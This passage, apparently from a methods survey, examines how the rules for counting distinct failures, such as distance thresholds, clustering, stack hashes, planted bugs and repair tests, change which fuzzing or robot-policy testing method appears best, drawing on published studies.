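At 6.5 cm the rule produces three groups, which is the correct number of root causes, but the groups are wrong. It merges the post failures with the slips and splits the glare failures in two, so the errors cancel out in the total. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a rule works.

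Scores based on pairs also give most of the weight to common bugs. A bug with 1,000 failures contributes 499,500 pairs and a bug with two failures contributes one, so a rule could give no rare bug a group of its own and still score well. The tester should therefore also report how many known bugs have at least one group of their own.

### Choosing a threshold before the comparison

The labelled failures should come from separate runs, because a tester who adjusts the threshold on the results being compared can pick the winner, as in the mug example. A safer procedure has five steps:

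1. Run all the methods with new random seeds, or on an earlier version of the policy, and collect their failures. Failures from random sampling alone would contain few near-duplicates.
2. Draw pairs from every range of distances, and draw extra pairs of rare failures. Cao and colleagues did something similar when they picked 30 driving failures to study, oversampling collisions and stuck cars because red-light violations dominated the pool.
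3. Ask people who don't know which method found each failure to label the pairs as same or different.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest F-measure, which is 2C/(G + T), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
5. Fix the threshold, then measure the precision and recall of the full rule on a second set of labelled failures. The second check is necessary because of chaining.

The extra pairs drawn in step 2 need a correction in step 4. Suppose a calibration set has 100 failures, which make 4,950 pairs, and the team labels 60 of those pairs.

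| Distance (cm) | Pairs labelled | Same cause | All pairs at this distance | F-measure with the threshold at the top of this range, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 20 | 18 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.5–1 | 12 | 8 | 150 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 1–3 | 12 | 4 | 700 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| over 3 | 16 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The team labelled one in five of the closest pairs but one in 250 of the most distant, so each labelled pair should count for all the pairs it represents. With this correction, recall at 1 cm falls from 81% to 21%, and the best threshold moves from 1 cm to 3 cm. The corrected figures depend heavily on two distant pairs with the same cause, so the team should label more distant pairs before trusting these figures.

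*Dynasto* set its thresholds with about 100 labelled scenarios, but few robot studies report a similar check. Most evidence on how badly counting rules can fail comes from ordinary software.

### What patches revealed about crash counts

*Fuzzing* tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and recording which ones crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so fuzzing tools try to discard duplicates. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, compares *coverage profiles*, which record the jumps a program makes between blocks of its code. It counts a crash as unique if the run makes a jump that no earlier crashing run made, or skips one that all earlier crashing runs made. Another common method treats crashes as duplicates if they have the same *stack hash*, a code computed from the last few functions active when the program crashed.

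In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues checked both methods on cxxfilt, a small program that decodes function names. They had 57,142 crashing inputs, all unique by coverage profile, from runs of AFL and an extension called AFLFast. Developers had spent years repairing the program since the version under test, so Klees and colleagues built all 812 later versions and ran every input on each one. If an input stopped crashing at some version, they attributed the crash to the bug that version fixed. They added automatic checks for hidden memory errors, in case a change had only masked a bug, and read each relevant change to make sure it fixed only one bug. They had to split one change into five.

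Nearly all of the crashes came from nine bugs. Counting by coverage profile overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,300. Stack hashes of the top three functions gave 595 groups, about 66 times the number of bugs. These totals pool all the runs, so the factors for single runs are smaller.

The table gives the stack-hash results for four of the nine bugs.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
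|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rule overcounted the common bugs by splitting them, and bug B was the worst case. Bug G, a rare bug, shows merging. Both of its hashes also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded the only evidence of it. About 16% of all hashes were shared between bugs.

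The overcount also affected the comparison. AFLFast found many more unique crashes per run than AFL, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). This is strong evidence against counting unique crashes, but it comes from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs behave the same way.

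### Better grouping, and its remaining errors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried to group crashes by root cause with a tool called *Igor*. Much of what a program does before it crashes is unrelated to the bug, so Igor first alters each crashing input to make the program run as little code as possible while still crashing at the same place. It then compares the simplified runs as graphs and clusters them, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. The researchers labeled the crashes by applying known patches one at a time.

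The tool sorted crashes from 39 bugs in ten programs into 48 groups. The table shows five of the programs. *Purity* is the average share of a group's crashes that come from its most common bug, so it falls when the tool merges different bugs. *Inverse purity* is the average share of a bug's crashes that land in its largest group, so it falls when the tool splits a bug across groups.

| Program | Bugs | Groups | Purity | Inverse purity |
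|---|---|---|---|---|
| x509 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| tiffcp | 5 | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| pdftoppm | 3 | 2 | 69% | 100% |
| char2svg | 5 | 8 | 100% | 67% |
| xmllint | 8 | 14 | 96% | 67% |

On the other five programs, the number of groups equalled the number of bugs. The tool had the best combined score on nine of the ten programs, but on pdftoppm it merged two bugs that a simple stack comparison separated perfectly. On xmllint, where eight bugs had produced 901 different call stacks, the tool still did much better than the alternatives. The test left out programs with only one known bug, where the silhouette score would force at least two groups.

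Rare bugs were a problem here too. When Jiang and colleagues kept only three crashes from one tiffcp bug, the clustering put them in another bug's group. After the tool generated 50 variations of those crashes, the bug got its own group. A robot tester could similarly rerun an isolated failure with small changes, provided the extra failures are used only for grouping and don't count towards any method's score.

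Known bugs can be mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues found one official vulnerability record that covered two different bugs, and three records in char2svg that described a single flaw, which three patches repaired in stages. Errors in these labels make any accuracy figure for a counting rule less reliable.

Newer tools use language models. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) turns each crash's call stack and memory-error report into embeddings and clusters them with HDBSCAN. On more than 300,000 crashes from 50 bugs, this was noticeably more accurate than earlier stack comparisons. It chooses its threshold without labels, by taking the clustering with the fewest groups among those that score well on density and stability. Herter and colleagues argue that a bug hidden by coarse grouping will probably show up again after the next round of repairs. That is reasonable for a team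 fixing bugs, but a comparison of methods has no next round, so a method that found the hidden bug would get no credit for it.

Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation*, train a model to compare crash reports, using pairs that developers have labelled as duplicates or not. One of their examples shows why fixed rules can fail. Two reports had the same error type, the same top function and 27 further identical functions in a row, but came from different bugs. The only useful difference was in the calls just below the top. The model ranked duplicates better than ten earlier methods, but training it takes many labelled pairs, which robot testers rarely have.

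*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the software inside a device that causes a crash while the processor is handling an interrupt, a hardware signal that pauses the main program. If the signal comes slightly later, one more function has run and the call stack is different, so the bug counts as two. The paper also describes two memory bugs that corrupt the same variable and then crash at the same place, so they count as one.

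*PatchIsland* (2026), a system that automatically repairs security bugs, treats a new crash as a duplicate if one of its existing patches stops it, without comparing crashes. As in any repair test, the patch has to be narrow. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of language models that hunt for bugs, still counts signatures made from the error type and up to three function names. It acknowledges that one defect can have several signatures and accepts this to get a stable identifier. Its totals therefore measure distinct crashes, and a model with a higher total has not necessarily found more bugs.

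### Putting known bugs back

Benchmark builders can avoid grouping failures by planting bugs that signal when they are triggered. LAVA-M, an early example, has 2,265 artificial bugs in four programs, but they are all of one simple type. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) instead puts 118 real bugs that developers had fixed back into seven widely used programs. Each bug has a small detector that reports whether a test reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the fault. A fuzzer may still fail to detect a fault it has triggered if the program doesn't crash. Knowing whether a bug was reached, triggered or detected helps to explain why a method missed it.

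*FirmReBugger* applies the same idea to device software, with 313 detectors, but runs them only after fuzzing, on replays of the inputs each fuzzer saved. This prevents the fuzzers from using the detectors as hints.

Planting known bugs can bias a benchmark. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) point out that known bugs favour the tools that originally found them, and that one bug can hide another when several old bugs are put into the same version. Developers may also tune a tool to the benchmark. They therefore ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs before identifying the bugs. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which an automatic rule based on the type of error and the top three functions reduced to 409 groups. Two engineers then reduced these by hand to 235 bugs. The automatic rule had overcounted by 74%, far less than the 66-fold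 overcount on cxxfilt, so a counting rule's error on one system does not reliably predict its error on another.

### When a wrong count still picks the right winner

Böhme and colleagues also tested whether a substitute measure can identify the better fuzzer. The usual substitute is code coverage, the amount of a program's code that a fuzzer executes. Using it is like scoring a robot falsification method by the variety of its scenarios. As a fuzzer covered more code during a run, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the rankings of the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs correlated only moderately (0.50). Among pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the two measures usually favored different fuzzers on 10% to 20% of programs. A high correlation over time is therefore not enough to justify using a measure to choose between methods.

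Counts of unique crashes were more reliable than their inflation would suggest. When two fuzzers differed significantly in both unique crashes and bugs, the one with more unique crashes found fewer bugs on only 3% of programs. That figure leaves out the most doubtful cases, such as AFL and AFLFast on cxxfilt, which would be excluded because they differed significantly in crashes but not in bugs. Over all ten fuzzers, the correlation between the rankings by unique crashes and by bugs was 0.65. An inflated count may be good enough to detect a large difference between methods, but a lead in unique crashes alone doesn't establish a lead in bugs.

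Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 to see whether researchers had followed the advice of Klees and colleagues. About 71% of the papers measured the discovery of known or new bugs, whereas Klees and colleagues had found that only about a quarter of 32 earlier papers counted bugs directly. The two figures use different definitions, so the real improvement may be smaller. But 61% of the papers used no benchmark, and 63% used no statistical test.

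Schloegel and colleagues also reran parts of eight papers. One tool, MemLock, uses the depth of the call stack to guide its search for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On three programs, it found significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but it found only three bugs while AFL found four. Schloegel and colleagues suggest that searching for deeper stacks may have produced more crashes that counted as unique. Counts of officially registered vulnerabilities were also unreliable, as six of the records that MemLock's developers reported referred to a single bug.

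### What carries over to robots

A counting rule can also split one robot failure into several or merge different ones. A shift in timing can make two identical falls look different, just as a late interrupt can with two identical crashes. But robot failures leave less evidence about their causes. A crashed program leaves a list of active functions, while a neural network usually performs the same sequence of calculations whether the robot succeeds or fails. Robot behaviour is also continuous, so the tester has to choose a distance measure and a threshold instead of checking for an exact match, as with stack hashes. Retraining a policy also leaves no series of old patches to replay.

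Driving systems made of separate modules are more like ordinary software. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs, which its developers identified by replaying recorded simulations and studying the critical events. Eighteen were in the Autoware driving system, 13 in a simpler driving agent and three in the simulator. The collision check helped reveal 76% of the bugs and checks for traffic violations 60%. Many bugs therefore had more than one symptom, and counting symptoms would have counted those bugs more than once.

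A benchmark needs a fixed list of known bugs, and such lists are scarce. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses faults that its researchers injected into a driving system, and acknowledges that choosing the faults and their triggers by hand is subjective. The researchers knew of no existing set of real bugs for locating the causes of driving violations, and could reconstruct only a few, partly because many reported bugs never lead to a violation.

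Some studies that appear to fill this gap call any failed scenario a "bug". In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) tested whether measures of a test suite's variety predict how many bugs it finds in automated vehicles. They used two existing sets of 28,964 and 5,639 scenarios, each with a failure rate of about 45%. From each set they drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, with the share of failures ranging from 5% to 75%. Their best measure maps the scenarios onto a plane and calculates the area where failures dominate. It correlated strongly with the number of failures on both sets, while common measures such as Euclidean distance and entropy correlated inconsistently.

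This correlation is partly built into the measure. An area where passes and failures overlap counts only if the failures outnumber the passes, so raising the share of failures from 5% to 75% should enlarge the total area even if every failure has the same cause. Neelofar and Aleti show that their measure increases with the number of failures, but their experiment can't show whether it increases with the number of defects.

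### Building a test with known answers

The nearest equivalent to Magma is a controller with planted defects. In the mug example, the team could start with a controller that works and add three faults, each with its own switch: ignoring the post, gripping too weakly, and misjudging the mug's position in glare. After the search, the team can run the repair test by switching off one fault at a time and rerunning each failure. Fifty failures and three faults would take 150 extra rollouts in a deterministic simulator.

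The team can also record Magma's three levels. A scenario reaches the glare fault if the image contains glare, triggers it if the estimated position shifts, and exposes it if the arm then drops the mug. As in *FirmReBugger*, the search methods shouldn't have access to these records. One fault can hide another here too, since an arm that hits the post never grips the mug, so the team should also test each fault alone. The faults should vary in how often they cause failures, because a rule that works on three common faults may still miss a rare one.

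Planted faults suit controllers with separate parts. For a learned policy, the team can instead remove a slice of the training data, such as every demonstration with the mug beyond 20 cm. It trains one group of policies with the slice and another without it, using several random starting points for each. Failures that appear consistently only in the second group probably come from the gap in the data. This evidence is weaker than switching a planted fault on and off would provide, because the policy may generalise across the gap and not fail, or the gap may cause failures elsewhere on the shelf. One gap can also lead to several behaviours, such as missing the mug and knocking it over. A rule that counts failure modes should separate these, but a rule meant to count root causes should count them as one.

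A third substitute is a family of scenarios simple enough to map completely, such as the cart-and-pole starting positions that Lin and colleagues mapped, or a mathematical function with failing regions chosen in advance. The tester then knows how many separate failing regions exist and can check whether the rule's count matches, even when one method has sampled a region hundreds of times and another only once. This test takes the least work of the three, but it checks only whether the rule counts regions correctly. The glare in the mug example caused failures in three separate regions, so a rule could pass this test and still count one defect as three.

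## How the counting rule changes which method looks best

A *ranking reversal* occurs when changing only the counting rule changes which method ranks higher. Several have already appeared in the mug example. The table applies rules from the earlier sections to the same twelve failures, eight from Method A (the optimiser) and four from Method B (random sampling).

| Counting rule | A | B | Ahead |
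|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts | 8 | 4 | A |
| Link failures within 0.05 cm | 8 | 4 | A |
| Round positions to whole centimetres | 3 | 4 | B |
| Keep failures more than 0.5 cm from those already kept | 3 | 4 | B |
| Link failures within 0.5 cm | 2 | 4 | B |
| Grid cells 2 cm wide | 2 | 4 | B |
| DBSCAN, each outlier its own group | 2 | 4 | B |
| DBSCAN, outliers discarded | 2 | 2 | tie |
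| k-means, k chosen by silhouette | 2 | 3 | B |
| Link failures within 7.5 cm | 1 | 2 | B |
| Link failures within 8 cm | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Leiden clustering, three neighbours | 3 | 2 | A |
| Root causes, by repair | 3 | 2 | A |
| Normalised entropy over four groups | 0.41 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean distance to the nearest other failure | 0.2 cm | 6.9 cm | B |
| Mean distance from a reference set (lower is better) | 4.3 cm | 0.2 cm | B |

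B leads in ten of the sixteen rows, but several of the rules are close variants of each other, so the reasons for A's four leads are more informative than the tally. The first two rules favor A because they count near-duplicates as distinct failures. Leiden clustering favors A because it splits A's dense block at 4–5 cm and merges B's isolated failures. Repeated sampling in one place is sometimes useful, though. A leads under the repair test because its dense block contained two defects, the post and the slipping grip, and only A sampled the block densely enough to find both.

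### Why fine and coarse rules favour different methods

The number of groups in one block of failures depends on how wide the groups are. Suppose a block has width L along each of d parameters and the tester divides the space into cells of width t. If the edges of the block line up with the grid, the block covers about (L/t)ᵈ cells, or a single cell if t is larger than L. A method that samples the block densely can fill all the cells, so its score rises quickly as t shrinks. With four parameters, halving t multiplies the number of cells by 16.

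The cart-and-pole illustration from the first section has four parameters. An optimiser and random sampling each had 1,000 rollouts. The optimiser found about 250 failures, all in one block, and random sampling found two. Suppose those two lie in different blocks.

| Cell width | Cells in the optimiser's block | Optimiser's highest possible score | Random sampling's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the block | 256 | 250 | 2 |
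| Half of the block | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| The whole block | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The whole scenario space | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the same rollouts, the optimiser leads by as much as 125 to 1 when the cells are small, trails when each block fits in one cell, and ties when one cell holds everything. Merging very few failures favours the method that finds the most, wherever they lie, while merging each block into one failure favours the method that reaches the most blocks. This is how random search could beat NSGA-II on Coverage Inverted Distance with a fifth as many failures.

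The effect of the cell width grows with the number of parameters. In a scene with 25 parameters, halving the width splits each cell into more than 33 million smaller ones, so almost every failure gets its own cell and the score is almost the same as the raw count. That is why Walker2D's 1,543 bugs filled 1,508 cells.

Very coarse counting rules produce ties because every method soon finds all the failures the rule treats as distinct. In the study of INDAGO-Nexus by Bartlett and colleagues, the versions of the tool found about 30 to 50 failures per run on the driving task, but only 5 to 6 unique ones. On the humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus and INDAGO both had a median of one unique failure. This tie is not evidence that the two tools are equally good, because the rule gives nearly every run the same score.

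### Exact replays in DreamTest

Xu and colleagues give the clearest example of a method's lead disappearing after duplicate failures are removed. Their tool, DreamTest, uses the log of a policy's training to train a *world model*, a surrogate that predicts an episode step by step to estimate whether a scenario would end in failure. They tested DreamTest on a parking agent, a simulated humanoid and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives from camera images. Each method proposed 50 scenarios per run for the simulator to check, and they ran every experiment ten times.

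Xu and colleagues combined each surrogate with up to three search algorithms. Ranking draws 3,000 new scenarios and submits the 50 that the surrogate rates most likely to fail. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber start from failures in the training log and alter them, so both can submit a scenario already in the log. They count a failure as novel only if it matches no logged failure after rounding every parameter to four decimal places.

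On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 scenarios, but 33.0 of them were exact replays. The 3.8 novel failures covered an average of 1.1 behavioural clusters. The same surrogate with ranking found 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 clusters, and its raw count should be almost the same because ranking draws new roads. The genetic algorithm therefore produced about three times as many raw failures as ranking, but ranking found about three times as many novel failures and covered more than four times as many clusters.

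Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model was too accurate for this kind of search. It identified the failing region around a logged road so precisely that the genetic algorithm stayed there, while noisier surrogates let the search drift away. The genetic algorithm did find more novel failures with two of the less accurate surrogates (5.5 and 6.7), but it found only 0.9 to 1.6 with the other three, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

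Whether to discard replays depends on the purpose. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella reran the parking agent's training failures and got 31 failures on average, more than INDAGO's genetic algorithm (27) or hill climber (13). The replayed failures were also as varied as the hill climber's. Replaying scores zero by definition under Xu and colleagues' rule, which is right for measuring how well a method discovers new failures. A team deciding whether its finished policy is ready for use would still want to know about all 31.

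### The leader changes with the number of clusters

Xu and colleagues grouped the novel failures with k-means for every number of clusters k from 2 to 40, to avoid depending on one choice of k. At each k, they used the same clusters for all methods and counted how many clusters each run reached.

With ranking, DreamTest reached the most clusters for almost every k on the parking and humanoid tasks. On DonkeyCar, several other surrogates reached more clusters than DreamTest when k was small, but DreamTest reached the most when k was larger. Xu and colleagues plot this crossover but don't state the k at which it happens.

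The methods' failure counts help to explain why the ranking changes with k. With ranking on DonkeyCar, DreamTest averaged 12.2 novel failures per run, and the best of the other surrogates averaged 6.8. At k = 2, no run can score more than 2, so extra failures add nothing once a run has reached both clusters. At k = 40, extra failures can land in clusters of their own, so DreamTest's lead at large k partly reflects its higher failure count. At small k, the other surrogates reached more clusters with about half as many failures, which suggests that their failures were spread more widely over the main kinds of behaviour.

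The two measures also disagreed on the parking task with the genetic algorithm. The simple neural-network classifier that INDAGO uses as its surrogate found slightly more novel failures than DreamTest (11.2 against 10.1), although the difference could be due to chance. But DreamTest reached more clusters for most values of k.

The hill climber works only with DreamTest and the classifier. On the humanoid and DonkeyCar, the cluster counts for these two surrogates were close, and the one with the higher count occasionally changed with k. A paper that reported a single k could have named either surrogate as the better one. Xu and colleagues report average cluster counts but no significance tests, so some of these changes may be noise.

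### Set-ups and trajectories can name different winners

The choice of what to compare can reverse a ranking as easily as the choice of threshold. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, each version of INDAGO generated 100 scenarios in each of ten runs. The table compares the two strongest versions, which both started from training failures and used the surrogate to decide which parameters to change. Evenness is the normalised entropy over groups.

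| Task | Measure | Genetic algorithm | Hill climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Failures | 42 | 11 |
| Driving | Evenness over groups of set-ups | 98% | 84% |
| Driving | Evenness over groups of trajectories | 13% | 87% |
| Driving | Groups of trajectories reached | 70% | 100% |
| Parking | Failures | 27 | 13 |
| Parking | Evenness over groups of set-ups | 2% | 93% |
| Parking | Evenness over groups of trajectories | 29% | 59% |
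| Parking | Groups of trajectories reached | 52% | 66% |

On the driving task, the genetic algorithm looks best when failures are grouped by comparing tracks, but the hill climber looks best when they are grouped by comparing drives. On the parking task, the hill climber leads under both groupings, and the genetic algorithm leads only on the raw count. Biagiola and Tonella recommend the hill climber overall, and suggest the genetic algorithm only when the number of failures matters more than their variety.

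### Faults, filled cells and spread

Mazouni and colleagues scored the same tests in three ways. They compared random testing with three guided methods on the lunar lander, the two-legged walker and the taxi:

- MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity search that selects tests in which the policy earns little reward.
- Novelty Search looks only for behaviour unlike what it has already seen, and ignores how badly the policy does.
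- MDPFuzz mutates earlier tests, and keeps those that lower the policy's reward or produce unfamiliar sequences of states.

Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. The first score is the number of distinct faults, meaning distinct starting situations in which the policy fails. The second is the number of cells in the behaviour grid that contain a fault. The third is the spread of the failure states, measured as the average distance from each state to its three nearest neighbours. The table gives the difference from random testing on each score.

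| Task | Method | Faults | Cells with a fault | Spread of failure states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | MAP-Elites | +206% | +189% | down by up to 30% |
| Lunar lander | Novelty Search | +152% | +138% | lower |
| Lunar lander | MDPFuzz | about equal | about equal | about +10% |
| Taxi | MAP-Elites | +12% | about equal | higher, but unstable |
| Taxi | Novelty Search | −23% | about equal | higher, but unstable |
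| Taxi | MDPFuzz | −27% | about equal | up by up to 50% |
| Walker | MAP-Elites | +30% | about equal | about equal |
| Walker | Novelty Search | +56% | about equal | about equal |
| Walker | MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | about equal |

On the taxi task, MDPFuzz ranks last of the four methods by number of faults and first by spread, and the methods can't be distinguished by the number of grid cells their faults fall in. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites is far ahead by number of faults and number of cells but behind random testing by spread. On the walker, the three guided methods find more faults than random testing, but their faults fall in no more cells than random testing's.

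The lunar lander's reversal may come largely from the score itself. Mazouni and colleagues varied only two numbers in this task, the horizontal and vertical components of the initial push, so the failure states can't fill more than a two-dimensional surface. If a method scatters more points over the same two-dimensional area, the typical distance between neighbours falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of points. MAP-Elites found 3.06 times as many faults as random testing, which on its own would reduce the distance by about 43% (1 − 1/√3.06). The observed fall was at most 30%. The craft may still have kept hitting the same edge of the terrain, but finding three times as many failures would have produced a similar fall even without that.

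The same correction doesn't fully account for the taxi result. Having 27% fewer faults would raise MDPFuzz's distances by about 17% in two dimensions, well short of 50%, so its failures probably were more spread out. A tester can remove the effect of the number of failures by drawing the same number at random from each method before computing the distances.

When Mazouni and colleagues described the walker's behaviour with four different pairs of features, Novelty Search ranged from finding 90% more faults than random testing to finding about 20% fewer. Novelty Search uses those features to choose its tests, so it ran different tests with each pair. That is a change of method, and it shows nothing about the counting rule. MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four pairs, by between 11.5% and 30%.

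### Replicating MDPFuzz

The original evaluation of MDPFuzz counted failures and concluded that steering the search towards unfamiliar sequences of states led to more of them. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original code, rewrote the tool and tested it on seven tasks. They compared it with random testing and with an otherwise identical fuzzer that doesn't steer towards unfamiliar sequences. Each method ran 5,000 tests, with five random seeds for most tasks.

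The simpler fuzzer found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz on every task. It found 33% more in CARLA, a driving simulator, and 175% more on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, and all three methods did equally well on the seventh, the lunar lander.

The ranking against random testing may depend on the counting rule here too. The replication team drew two-dimensional maps of the faults that each method found. On four tasks, the faults were spread similarly across methods. On CARLA and on a task where several agents navigate together, random testing's faults were scattered widely, while the fuzzers' faults gathered in a few clusters that random testing had covered less. A rule that counts each cluster as one failure could shrink or reverse the fuzzers' lead on these two tasks. The maps can't confirm this, because reducing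 as many as 406 parameters to two dimensions distorts the distances between faults. They also don't show whether the fuzzers' clusters contain failures that random testing missed, in which case no single method found everything.

On the taxi task, the ranking of MDPFuzz and random testing reversed between two studies that used the same counting rule. MDPFuzz found more faults than random testing in the replication, but 27% fewer in the fault-diversity study. Both studies used an enlarged taxi map, 5,000 tests and a plain count of faults. However, each trained its own taxi policies, and they described their mutations differently. Either difference could have affected the result. Isolating the effect of the counting rule therefore requires scoring the same recorded failures under two rules.

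### Many unique failures, few modes in Dynasto

In the *Dynasto* tests, methods tie when the counting rule is coarse enough. The tool first trains the other car on the highway to provoke collisions, and counts a collision as valid only if that car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. It then replays the successful manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. Each method had 4,000 evaluations per run, which the full tool split into 3,000 for training and 1,000 for the search over starting conditions. The researchers ran each experiment at least ten times on each of two driving controllers.

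They used hand-labelled scenarios to set both the near-duplicate threshold and the number of neighbours for clustering. Clustering then grouped the roughly 200 unique failures per controller into about 12 modes, or about 17 per mode.

The relevant comparison keeps the training step and changes only how the tool searches the starting conditions. On the second controller, a genetic algorithm found 31% more unique failures than random search, with a medium effect size. It also found more on the first controller, with a large effect size. When the researchers counted clusters instead, the genetic algorithm's lead fell to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

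The advantage shrinks because both methods are likely to find every common mode. Suppose the genetic algorithm finds 200 failures and random search finds 150, and each failure falls independently into one of 12 equally common modes. Both methods would almost certainly find all 12, since even random search would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing one. The methods can differ noticeably only on rare modes. In about 22% of runs (0.99¹⁵⁰), random search would miss a mode that accounts for 1% of failures, compared with about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) for the genetic algorithm. Ten runs are far too few to detect a difference that small.

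The lack of a significant difference therefore shows that the genetic algorithm's extra failures were mostly new variations of modes that random search also found, not that the genetic algorithm is no better. Random search over the starting conditions did nearly as well at finding what the controller gets wrong, but someone collecting varied collisions for retraining might still prefer the genetic algorithm.

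The full tool leads the trained adversary alone under both rules, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper gives the advantage in clusters as up to 70% in one passage and 50% in another.

### Four scores and three leaders

A contest can produce different winners under different scores. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, which tested an in-car assistant that answers questions from the owner's manual, gave each tool two hours per run to find questions for which the assistant left out a safety warning. The competition's organisers reported these results:

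| Score | Leading entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | CRISP | 898 |
| Share of tests that failed | Exida | 57% |
| Share of failure clusters reached | ATLAS | 83% |
| Overall ranking | ATLAS | 0.59 |

Of the four entrants, CRISP found the most failures but had the lowest failure rate and the lowest cluster coverage, which averaged about 67%. It builds questions from ready-made phrases, which probably let it run more tests in two hours. CRISP came last in the overall ranking, which averaged the failure rate, the cluster coverage and the share of the manual's warnings that the assistant had ignored, and left out the number of failures.

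The organisers also ran a simple baseline that prompts a language model for questions about randomly chosen warnings. Averaged from their published figures over the eight combinations of assistant, manual and language model, its coverage was 85%, the highest of any method and slightly above that of ATLAS. Its overall score was 0.51, behind three of the four entrants, because only 28% of its tests failed.

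### What this means for Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation has an explicit setting for how far to explore, so the counting rule can decide which setting looks best. At each step, the method uses an *acquisition function* to choose the next scenario from the surrogate's predictions. A common one is the lower confidence bound:

LCB(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted score for scenario x, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and β sets the weight of the uncertainty. The method runs the scenario with the lowest LCB. A small β makes it exploitative, so it returns to places where it expects low scores. A large β makes it exploratory, and it tries places it knows little about.

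In the mug example, suppose that a rollout fails when its score is below zero and that the optimiser has already found failures at 4.8 and 5.0 cm. It is considering two positions:

| Mug position | Predicted score | Uncertainty | LCB with β = 1 | LCB with β = 2 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 cm | −1.0 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | almost 100% |
| 20.0 cm | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | about 25% |

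With β = 1 the optimiser tests 4.9 cm, and with the more exploratory β = 2 it tests 20 cm. If the tester links failures within 0.05 cm of each other, the rollout at 4.9 cm adds almost one distinct failure on average and the one at 20 cm adds a quarter, so β = 1 looks about four times as productive. If the linking distance is 0.5 cm, the rollout at 4.9 cm adds none and the one at 20 cm still adds a quarter, so only β = 2 looks productive. A team that tunes β to maximise a count with a small linking distance will therefore end up with an optimiser that keeps finding nearly the same failure.

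Methods for estimating failure probabilities face the same trade-off. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) compares several acquisition functions for locating the boundary between passing and failing. One of them, U, concentrates on refining the boundary it has already found. It can converge quickly when there is a single clear boundary, but it may miss whole failure regions when there are several separate ones. The paper recommends exploring early to find the boundaries and exploiting later to refine them. A single score at the end of the budget can hide the difference between these phases, because an optimiser that is still exploring may have found few failures.

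Some variants of Bayesian optimisation search for a varied set of solutions. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) notes that looking for one best solution often makes Bayesian optimisation too exploitative, and describes an earlier method that keeps a set of good solutions at least a fixed distance apart. *Expected Diverse Utility (EDU)* (2024) adds a preference for unexplored solutions to the acquisition function, but only for those the surrogate model predicts to be promising. These methods are well suited to finding separate failures, but scoring them with the same distance measure they use to search would favour them, as it did AutoFuzz.

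A tester can also measure exploration directly. In *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose two measures, the length of the shortest route through every point the optimiser tried and the entropy of those points. Neither requires grouping failures, so they can help explain why two optimisers swap ranks when the counting rule changes. However, they measure only how widely an optimiser searched, and a wide search may find no failures.

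### When the ranking is stable

If one method reaches every group of failures that another reaches, making the counting rule coarser by merging groups can never put the second method ahead, though the two may tie. Any merged group that the second method reaches contains an original group that both methods reached, so the first method reaches the merged group too.

The mug example meets this condition at a threshold of 0.5 cm, where B reaches all four groups and A reaches two. B stays ahead at 6.5 and 7.5 cm and ties at 8 cm. The condition fails at 0.05 cm. A reaches eight groups there and B reaches four, but they share only the one at 4.4 cm, so either method could lead after merging.

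The guarantee holds only for rules that merge existing groups. Raising the threshold in single linkage merges groups, and so does doubling the width of grid cells if every new border is also an old one. Going from k = 5 to k = 4 in k-means may not, because the algorithm can redraw all the groups. The guarantee also doesn't hold for rules that split a group, so A could still win when failures are counted by root cause.

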